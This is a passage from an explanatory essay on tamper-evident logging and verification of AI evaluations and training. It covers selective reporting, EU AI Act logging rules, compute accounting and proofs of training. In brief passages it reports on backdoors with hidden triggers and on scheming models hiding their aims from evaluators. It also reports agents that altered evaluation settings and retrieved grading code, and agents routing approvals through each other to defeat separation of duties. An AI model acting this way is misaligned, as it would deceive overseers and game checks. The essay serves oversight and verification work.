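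A log could have helped here. If the entry for a score includes a hash of the weights that were tested, anyone who downloads the released model can hash its weights and check whether the two match. This works only if the writer hashes the file it actually tested.

### Evaluations

The hash in May's entry can reveal later changes to the results, and to the test questions and the model's answers if the developer includes them. Whether a score of 96 is useful to the hospital depends on how the developer ran the test.

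Test questions can leak into training data, one of the risks Mahari and colleagues attribute to poor records of where data came from. Suppose 50 of the 100 cases in the visit-note test were also in the training dataset. The model passes all 50 of those and 46 of the other 50. It scores 96, and every figure in the entry is correct, but its pass rate on notes it hasn't seen is 92%. It therefore misses a follow-up step in one new note out of 12 or 13, when the hospital expects one in 25.

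The score also depends on prompts and settings. The developer might have written detailed instructions for the test, whereas the hospital's doctors type a single line. The developer might also have let the model try each case three times and counted the best draft, or used a lenient scoring program. An entry that reads "96 out of 100" is accurate in all these cases, unless the developer also presents the result as the model's performance in ordinary use. Full details of the set-up would let the hospital judge how relevant the score is to its own use, but they wouldn't reveal that the developer had run the test several times and reported only one result.

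A model may also behave differently during a test than in use. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor with two triggers, which stays dormant unless both are present. An attacker could make one trigger something that appears only at the target's workplace, such as a company name, so the developer would never see the harmful behaviour in its own tests. They also warn that a future model capable of scheming could hide its aims from evaluators. In either case, the developer would log exactly what it observed, and the entry would still mislead the hospital.

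An entry can be false because the test is no longer the one the developer designed. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 AI agents gained the ability to run commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The company did not describe this as a problem with a tamper-evident log. But if software had automatically hashed and signed a score after such a change, the entry would have passed every integrity check, and the developer would have had no reason to doubt it.

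The writer and an outside expert can also disagree about what the evidence means. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report assessing the dangers from its own models. One section considered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version, in which Anthropic wrote that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

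That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a private version of the report. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic was less certain in that version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

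METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It therefore questioned part of the report's substance, although nobody had altered the report and 1.97 is less than 2.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The result of the benchmark analysis could range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on an assumption about task difficulty. The assessment also describes October, so a higher figure in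 it would not prove that the August report was wrong about July.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the public version of the assessment, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

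A log could have preserved the public report and a commitment to the private one, which would help someone who suspected that the company had published a more favorable view than it held. It would not show how fast the research had progressed.

### Which false entries does a signature deter?

A false entry can come about in four ways, which differ in what the writer knew:

| Cause | How May's entry could be false | What the developer knew |
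|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A bug in the scoring program counts blank drafts as passes | It took reasonable care and did not know |
| Careless description | The entry describes the test cases as real hospital notes, but staff wrote half of them | It could easily have found out |
| Deliberate falsehood | The model scores 91 and the developer logs 96 | It knew |
| Compromise | An intruder changes the scoring program before the test | It did not know, but the intruder did |

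A reader can't tell these four cases apart from the entry alone, because each produces a valid signature over a false statement. Even when the facts are public, the cause may not be. A wrong licence label on Hugging Face could be a mistake or an attempt to make a dataset more popular, and a provider that substitutes a model could be trying to save money or handle high demand.

A signature does most to deter deliberate falsehood, because it stops the writer from later denying what it claimed. A developer that cares only about money will lie if its gain is greater than its expected loss:

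```
expected loss = chance of discovery
              x chance of proving who made the claim
              x cost of being caught
```

Suppose a false score would win the developer a contract worth $1 million, but the developer would lose $10 million if the score were found to be false and the hospital could prove who had claimed it. The chance of discovery is 20%. Without a signature, the chance of proof is 40%, because the developer can blame a salesman or a garbled email. The expected loss is $800,000, which is less than the contract is worth, so the developer gains by lying. A signed log entry raises the chance of proof to nearly 100% and the expected loss to about $2 million, which is more than the contract is worth.

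If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the expected loss is about $500,000 even with a signature, and the developer still gains by lying. A signature therefore probably deters lying most where outsiders can check the claim, though these numbers are invented and real companies also care about their reputations and consciences. A licence label is fairly easy to check against the author's page. A customer can test for a few cents whether a provider is running a model with published weights. A score from a private test of a secret model is much harder to check, so a signature on it probably deters less.

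Signatures do less to deter careless description. A manager who has to sign an entry may read it more closely and ask where the test cases came from. This won't happen if software signs thousands of entries a day and nobody reads them. Vague wording also weakens this deterrent. If the entry describes the cases only as "clinical notes", the developer can defend it whether the notes came from a hospital or its own staff.

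Summaries can easily lose qualifications even when nobody wants to mislead. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but leaves out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. A developer could make the same kind of mistake when condensing a long evaluation into one field of a log entry.

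Signing can't deter a developer from errors it doesn't know it is making. The prospect of signing may encourage the developer to check its scoring program first, but some bugs will survive the check. Making the record easy to correct helps more. One model comes from METR (2026), which in March 2026 published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. A developer could likewise add a corrected entry to a log and leave the old one in place. But if readers treated every correction as an admission of wrongdoing, developers might stop making corrections or make their claims vaguer.

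A signature does almost nothing to deter an intruder, because it carries the developer's name. It may even help him, since the hospital will trust a signed score more than an unsigned one. The developer gains a reason to protect its scoring program and keys, because it will be held responsible for whatever they produce. If patients are harmed, investigators who start from the signature will suspect the developer first, and the developer will need evidence from outside the entry to show that someone else changed the test.

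## How can anyone tell that an event was never logged?

Suppose one developer of a visit-note model ran its safety evaluation five times in May and logged only the best score, 96, while another ran it once, scored 96 and logged that. Apart from names and dates, the two logs contain the same entries, and every inclusion and consistency proof for both is valid. The hospital cannot determine by any calculation on either log whether the developer left out other runs.

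The proofs cover only log entries, and nobody submitted the four missing runs to the log, so its operator has no record of them. A monitor who reads the whole log can confirm that it contains no other evaluation of this model, but can't rule out that others took place.

### Complete by what rule?

Whether a log is complete depends on the rule for what must go into it. Suppose the developer scored the model 40 times on ten cases each while fixing bugs, started two full runs that crashed, and finished five, then logged only the one that scored 96. Under the rule "log the evaluation that supports the release", that one entry is enough. Under "log every finished run on all 100 cases", four entries are missing. Under "log every run of any length, finished or not", 46 are missing.

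A developer that follows the loosest of these rules isn't hiding anything, but the hospital may assume that it follows a stricter one. The developer should therefore state its rule in the log, including a deadline for entries, because without a deadline a missing entry might only be late. Small differences in the rule's wording matter. In the framework by Ojewale and colleagues, an evaluation entry is made when a test finishes, so if staff stopped a run halfway because it was going badly, they could leave it out without breaking that rule.

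### What European law requires

The logging rule in the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I lists the product laws), and AI for sensitive uses, such as biometric identification (Annex III). A tool that only drafts visit notes might not count as high-risk.

The main requirement in the European Commission's *Article 12* is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The article sets no further logging requirements for most systems, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

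Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, is the exception. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An inspector could test such a log for completeness, since every use should have an entry. The logs don't have to include the input data from searches that found no match.

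Two other articles deal with keeping the logs:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

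Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces in full, providers of high-risk systems must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. Six months is short for some investigations. If a hospital started using a high-risk system in September and noticed a pattern of missed follow-ups the next June, the first logs might already have been deleted.

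None of these duties applies yet. Guides written before July 2026 may give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The *Article 12* page on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the same new dates. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is broad because a company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the date can keep selling others of the same type and model.

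The amendments could also narrow the duties for some products. Where a product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit certain requirements of the Act, including those in Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery moves to its own regulation, to which the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's.

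None of the three articles requires tamper evidence or an entry for every evaluation, and the 2026 regulation doesn't change their wording. They would allow a provider to keep its logs in an ordinary file that its own staff can edit. Annex IV of the Act separately requires test logs and signed, dated test reports, but it doesn't specify whether these must include abandoned or repeated runs. The appliedAI Institute recommends tracking experiments and dataset versions as a way to meet Article 12. That would produce a fuller record than the article requires.

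ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard for AI logging, may fill in some of the detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. That description doesn't mention tamper evidence either.

Voting on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 had closed by 11 February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public consultation, so neither was finished. The European standard matters more for the law because authorities would presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

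### Reporting only the best result

A developer can mislead people with a log in which every score is true. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, let a few large developers test several versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. One of them was the experimental version whose ranking it advertised.

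LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness and invited all developers to submit more models for testing. Equal access would make the competition fairer, but a reader would still see only the best scores.

Logging only the best of several evaluation runs misleads people who rely on the log. Suppose the visit-note model correctly handles 91% of notes, and each evaluation draws 100 new cases from a very large collection. In five runs it scores 89, 92, 90, 88 and 96, and the developer logs only the 96. The hospital then expects the model to miss a follow-up step in one note out of 25, but it will miss one in about 11.

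A score of 96 or more is unusual for this model, with a chance of about 4.74% in any single run. The chance that at least one of several runs reaches it is much higher:

```
chance = 1 - (1 - 0.0474)^(number of runs)
```

| Number of runs | Chance that the best score is at least 96 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 62% |

A reader who knows that the developer ran the test 20 times will give little weight to a score of 96. A log that omits the number of runs therefore leaves the reader unable to interpret the score.

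Choosing the best of several different versions, as Meta could on LMArena, is more defensible, because the winner is probably better than the average version. But the winner's score is still partly luck, so it will usually be lower on a new test. A developer can correct for this by testing the chosen version once more on new cases and reporting only that score.

### Registering a test before running it

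The usual remedy for selective reporting is to announce a test before anyone knows the result. Leading medical journals adopted this rule for clinical trials in 2005, refusing to publish new trials whose organisers hadn't registered them before enrolling patients. A tamper-evident log suits this purpose because it fixes the order of entries. For the visit-note model, registration could work as follows:

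1. The developer logs a plan. It includes the hashes of the weights, prompts and scoring program, a commitment to the test cases, the number of runs, and a deadline for the results.
2. The log operator returns a receipt.
3. The developer runs the tests and logs every result, including crashes, with the plan's identifier.
4. After the deadline, a monitor looks for plans without results.

If the developer registers five runs but logs only one score, a 96, anyone can see that four scores are missing. The hospital might not learn what those scores were, but it can ask, and it can give less weight to the 96 until it gets an answer.

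The developer could still run the test secretly first and register it only after getting a good score. With the same cases and settings, a second run would probably produce a similar result. To prevent this, the developer could commit to a pool of 10,000 cases and let a public random number, published after registration, pick the 100 to use. The developer could then learn from secret runs how good the model is, but not whether the 100 cases picked will be ones it does unusually well on. The developer could still train the model on the whole pool, so it would be safer for an outside evaluator to hold the cases.

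Registration can allow the informal testing developers need to find bugs, while separating it from the tests they present as evidence. Registration works only if customers give registered scores more weight, since otherwise a developer gains nothing by registering.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, did something similar for a speed test of logging software, preregistering it and completing all 720 planned runs, 20 for each of 36 combinations of settings. The test program hashed the source code before and after the run, and any change would have invalidated the results. The program also refused to reuse an output folder, which prevents someone from overwriting a disappointing attempt but would not have revealed an attempt in a different folder.

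### Numbering events and saving them first

Sequence numbers make some omissions visible. If a log contains events 1, 2 and 4, event 3 is missing. The source of the events, such as the program that launches each evaluation, has to assign these numbers. An entry's position in the log doesn't show omissions, because the log operator numbers only what it receives.

Even when entries are numbered, readers can't tell whether the most recent ones are missing. If the program that launches evaluations has started 50 but logged only the first 47, the log runs from 1 to 47 with no gap. The program can fix this by logging its current count at regular intervals, including when nothing has happened. A developer that controls the program could still reset the counter or launch an evaluation some other way.

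Records can also be lost by accident. Much software acts first and saves the record in the background, so a crash between the two steps loses it. To avoid this, the software must save the record before the action proceeds. An evaluation program could withhold the test cases until it had a receipt for the record, and a server could wait for one before loading new weights.

Beshane built such a system for decisions about whether a request to an AI system complies with a policy. Beshane's system numbers each decision, saves a record and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record would survive a crash. If saving fails, it stops, because carrying on would leave a gap. When it restarts, it checks that the numbers run from zero without a break.

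Beshane measured what this costs with four requests in progress at a time:

| When the system returns its answer | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Without keeping a record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| After handing the record to the operating system, which may not have saved it yet | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After the operating system confirms that it has saved the record | 16 ms | about 242 |

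A delay of 16 milliseconds would hardly matter to a doctor waiting several seconds for a draft. The limit of 242 requests per second could be a problem for a large service, and adding more workers didn't raise it, because each record had to be saved before the next. Databases often avoid this by saving many records in one operation, but Beshane's figures are for saving them one at a time. The figures come from one computer and a simple policy, and they measure how much making records durable slows the system, but not how many records the faster method loses.

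Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, did measure losses. Jing's system splits the work of an AI agent among four roles. One proposes an action, another approves or refuses it, a third carries it out, and a fourth reviews the records. When actions came one after another, the log had a full set of records for every action. When several programs wrote to the file at once, many records vanished:

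| Programs writing at once | Records lost at first | Records lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The programs had interfered with each other, and nobody had attacked the system. The file also contained 12 torn lines. Software reading the log skipped damaged lines without a warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them. All the proofs from a Merkle tree built on the surviving records would have been valid.

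The repair allowed only one program to write at a time and made it wait until the computer had saved the record. This eliminated the losses in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. That figure isn't comparable with Beshane's because the two measurements used different starting methods and computers. Other software might lose more or fewer records than Jing's did, but the experiment shows that a log can pass a test under light load and still lose almost a third of its records under heavy load.

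Neither system records an action that bypasses it. Beshane explicitly excludes such bypasses and warns that a dishonest operator could drop records before sealing them into a signed Merkle tree. Coverage can be incomplete even at a leading developer. METR found in October 2026 that OpenAI had not monitored some of its training runs, and OpenAI has since extended its coverage.

### Records that other people hold

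Many events involve someone outside the company who may have their own record. If a hospital sends 10,000 requests in September and the developer's log has entries for 9,940 of them, 60 are missing. An outside evaluator knows how many versions of a model it tested, as LMArena did. A data supplier knows what it delivered, and a cloud company knows how many hours of computing it billed. Accountants make the same kind of comparison when they check a company's books against its bank statements.

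The two sides should compare individual events as well as totals, because a developer could add invented entries to make the totals match. Receipts make this easier, because a customer that keeps Beshane's signed receipts can challenge the operator to produce the matching records. The operator then can't drop a decision unnoticed after acknowledging it.

A company can also check its own records against each other. In Jing's system, an action taken without a recorded approval would stand out. This check becomes slower as the log grows. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce about 50,000 entries in a month or two. At that size, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds, or 228 after an improvement to the search. Separating the roles gives less assurance when the same people control all of them. Jing quotes a warning that AI agents can defeat the separation by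 routing approvals through each other, and four departments with the same boss might do the same.

If a developer tests its own model on its own computers, there may be no record of the test outside the company. The remaining physical evidence is the computing power the test used.

### Accounting for computing power

A data centre has a limited number of chips, and each can do only so much work in a month. An inspector who knows the total capacity can subtract the work that the log describes and ask about the rest. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 720,000 chip-hours:

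| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training in the log | 500,000 |
| Serving customers | 130,000 |
| Evaluations in the log | 40,000 |
| Idle time and repairs | 30,000 |
| Unexplained | 20,000 |

The developer now has to explain 20,000 chip-hours. It could hide them by exaggerating how much computing the logged training run needed, so the inspector also needs an independent estimate of that amount.

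*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for countries that have agreed on limits to AI but don't trust each other. It considers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would check the declared uses, partly by re-running some of the work, and also look for undeclared ones. The paper divides this second task, a completeness problem, into accounting for all the work at known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one.

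They propose six largely independent layers of verification, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
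| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips are doing | Inspectors probably need separate trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Questioners look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
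| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and network taps would capture that traffic. Both sides would vet the taps, and it might be possible to add them to existing data centres. Nobody yet has a reliable way to infer from the captured data that the chips ran the declared work and nothing else. A tap between chips might also capture little of a small job that fits on one chip.

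Sensors would collect less sensitive information. If a developer declared that its chips were idle all weekend but the power meter showed them working at full capacity, inspectors would know that something was missing from the log, but not what. To estimate the amount of computing from a power reading, they would need good models of how efficiently a given job runs on given chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. The sensors also need tamper-proof enclosures, and inspectors need tests for code and data designed to fool them.

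Even perfect taps and sensors would cover only the data centres where they are installed. Inspectors would also need to track who has the chips, for instance by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the chips they find in declared data centres. Missing chips could be broken, resold or running in secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could help find hidden sites, with satellite images and public information as weaker supplements.

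In July 2025, many of the technical parts did not exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues judged that a determined country could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, so they would limit it to very large projects.

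That limit excludes the visit-note model, and its missing evaluation runs would probably be too small to detect anyway. If each run takes eight chips for half an hour, it uses 4 chip-hours, so the four missing runs would use 16, or about 0.002% of the month's total. The 20,000 unexplained chip-hours could include 5,000 such runs. Computing records could expose a large secret training run, but a hospital that wants to know about a few bad test scores would do better with advance registration, an outside evaluator, or an employee willing to report them.

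## Can the first entry be checked instead of trusted?

An evaluator with access to the visit-note model can check May's score by repeating the test. March's and April's entries are harder to check. Together they imply that the developer trained April's weights on March's dataset, but both hashes would be the same even if it had trained those weights on other data. A verifier, someone who checks a claim without taking the developer's word for it, has three main ways to test the link. They can repeat part of the training, check a mathematical proof that the training followed the stated procedure, or rely on a chip that signs a record of what it ran.

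### Re-running part of the training

Training consists of many steps. In each one, the software runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. During training, developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, in case a computer fails.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) turned this habit into a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer records a checkpoint every so many steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples it used between checkpoints, and hashes of those examples. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, repeats the steps in between, and compares the result with the later one. The main cost to the trainer is storage:

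```
storage = (total steps / steps between checkpoints)
          x size of one checkpoint
```

If the visit-note model's weights take up 14 gigabytes and the developer keeps 1,000 checkpoints, it needs 14 terabytes.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that other researchers found ways to fool this check, and proposes a stricter one. An impostor in an ownership dispute gains little from forging a record if the forgery takes more computing power than training a model. A developer that wants to hide a forbidden dataset might use that much, so the stricter protocol has to withstand forgers with any realistic amount of computing power.

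The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier can re-run any segment between two checkpoints, but this is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for cheaper evidence that the model had seen particular data at a particular time. They found that models briefly memorise what they have just trained on. The test uses the model's loss on a text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text:

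```
memorisation = average loss on held-out examples
               - loss on this example
```

Held-out examples are ones the developer did not use for training. Suppose the average loss on held-out notes stays at 3.0, while the loss on one training note falls from 2.9 at checkpoint 39 to 2.6 at checkpoint 40. Memorisation of that note, measured as the gap between the two losses, has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, which suggests that the model trained on it between the two checkpoints. Memorisation then gradually falls as the model forgets the note.

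The jumps also limit how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. The verifier finds a mark that a tenth of the held-out notes fall below. About a tenth of any skipped notes should fall below it too, because the model never saw them either. This gives an upper limit:

```
share skipped <= share of declared notes below the mark / 10%
```

If 2% of the declared notes fall below the mark, the developer skipped at most about 20% of them, and perhaps none.

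A transcript could pass these tests even if other transcripts lead to the same weights. In the simplest forgery, the developer claims that training started from the finished weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by making the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data. The developer hashes each example, then hashes all the results together with a small random number to produce a seed. A public program uses the seed to generate the starting weights and shuffle the examples. If the developer later replaces one patient's record, the seed and the entire order change, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints.

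For their main experiments, they trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (weights) on about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved 18 checkpoints. They also analysed published checkpoints of larger models with up to a billion parameters. On average, memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the very next checkpoint, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. They then tested several kinds of false transcript:

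| False transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two separate runs, presented as one | The weights jumped where the runs met, and later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data |
| Checkpoints calculated by blending two others, without training | The memorisation pattern was missing |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data skipped | The upper limit was low for honest segments and higher for the others |
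| Undeclared data added to one segment | The memorisation test missed it, but the weights moved unusually far and re-running the segment exposed the difference |

Running the new tests on 1% of the examples would take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Re-running segments takes additional compute. The protocol can't detect small additions, so it could miss a few pirated books. It would probably also miss 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in an experiment mentioned earlier.

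### A data centre that both sides trust

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, code and weights and will keep them secret. Many developers would refuse, and the visit-note developer might have no right to share its patient records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a remedy for countries that distrust each other. The verifier re-runs part of the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak it. For the visit-note model, this could work as follows:

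1. The developer logs a hash of every segment of the transcript.
2. A public random number, published afterwards, picks the segments to check.
3. The developer sends those segments to the data centre, which compares them with the logged hashes and repeats the training.
4. The data centre reports only whether each result matched.

The log stops the developer from waiting to see which segments the verifier picks and then preparing only those. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientists built on this principle. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer publishes one Merkle root for all the checkpoints from that pass. Segments are then chosen at random for checking, and the trainer can delete the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

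Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A hospital and a developer might be able to use an audit firm they both already trust, but the firm would need hardware that could reproduce the training. If that hardware is expensive, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer re-run a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks a smaller piece, and the two repeat the process until the piece is small enough for the verifier to re-run.

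### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the transcript has n segments, of which k are false, and the verifier re-runs s of them, chosen at random. Its chance of picking at least one false segment is:

```
chance = 1 - C(n - k, s) / C(n, s)
```

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from n. The fraction is the chance that every segment the verifier picks is honest. With 1,000 segments, of which the verifier re-runs 100, the results are:

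| False segments | Chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.6% |

The verifier does a tenth of the original training work in each case. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 10 false segments, it would have to re-run about 260 segments, and to have the same chance of picking a single false segment, it would have to re-run 950. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a developer that used a different dataset throughout, but poor at finding one false segment. The verifier can improve its odds by also re-running any segment in which the weights moved unusually far.

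Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler formula, which multiplies together the chances that each draw misses. With 1% of segments false and 100 draws, it gives a 63% chance of catching at least one, and their measurements roughly matched its predictions. They also tried to detect cheating from statistics about each training step. This caught strong tampering, but some re-running is still necessary because no statistical test they tried could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics. They tested only very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Checking a submission took under 1.5 seconds, but the verifier first had to train a reference model, so the whole process took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computing as one retraining.

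### Numerical noise and reinforcement learning

The formula assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it, but even an honest segment rarely produces exactly the same weights twice. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds their sum to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this variation to the units that multiply matrices inside NVIDIA's chips, whose rounding rules and order of addition are partly unspecified.

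The verifier therefore has to accept a result that is close enough. Choi and colleagues measure closeness relative to how far the weights moved:

```
difference = distance between the re-run and logged end points
             / average distance the two runs moved from the start
```

If the weights moved 10 units and the re-run ended 0.2 units from the logged checkpoint, the difference is 2% of that movement. If honest repeats differ by up to 3%, the verifier would accept this and reject a difference of 30%. A tolerance leaves some room for cheating, and Choi and colleagues warn that changes to the weights too small to detect could insert a backdoor.

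Developers can reduce the noise, but doing so can slow training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes a method in which a trusted auditor repeats the training while controlling these hardware differences. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips. It also reports that, for one common way of splitting large models across chips, the repeatable settings reduce the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64% to 89%. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy where developers have optimised training for speed.

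Reinforcement learning is harder to check. The model produces answers, a program or person scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's own answers are the training data, so nobody has the full dataset at the start and the developer can't derive a seed from it. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol. A developer could save the answers and let a verifier repeat some of the updates, but this check would lack the protocol's protection against a second transcript that leads to the same weights. This gap is serious because the abilities of leading models increasingly depend on reinforcement learning.

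### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For the visit-note model, the developer would prove roughly that it knows a dataset matching one commitment, and that running the published training program on that dataset, from specified starting weights, produces weights matching a second commitment. The developer hands over the commitments and the proof, and the verifier checks them with a short program, without repeating any training or seeing any patient records.

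To make the proof, software rewrites the training as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. When a function is awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Matrix multiplication consists mostly of long sums, and the sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up.

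Suppose the developer claims that g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 15 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. They proceed as follows:

1. The developer adds up the cases for y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 5 + 5x. The verifier works out its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 15.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, at which 5 + 5x is 40. The developer sends g(7, y), which is 15 + 10y. The values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 15 and 25, and the verifier confirms that they add up to 40.
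3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, at which 15 + 10y is 55. It then confirms that g(7, 4) is also 55.

To defend a false total of 16, the developer would have to send a false expression in step 1, such as 5 + 6x, which matches the true expression only at x = 0. In a real proof, the verifier picks x from an enormous range of numbers, so it would almost certainly catch the lie later. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. The function g would involve secret weights and data, so the developer reveals g's value at the one point chosen in step 3 and proves that this value fits its commitment.

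A proof is quick to check but slow to make. Ordinary training uses the short, low-precision numbers that AI chips are designed for, whereas many proofs use whole numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate result, not just the final weights. Xia and colleagues report that for one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proving software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one chip only by processing the model a layer at a time.

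Early systems handled only small models. *zkDL* (2023) could prove a training step for a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes per step for a different network of similar size, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The largest models for which anyone has proved training steps have 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached this size by proving LoRA, a less compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

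| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step, 64 examples | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step, 1 example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
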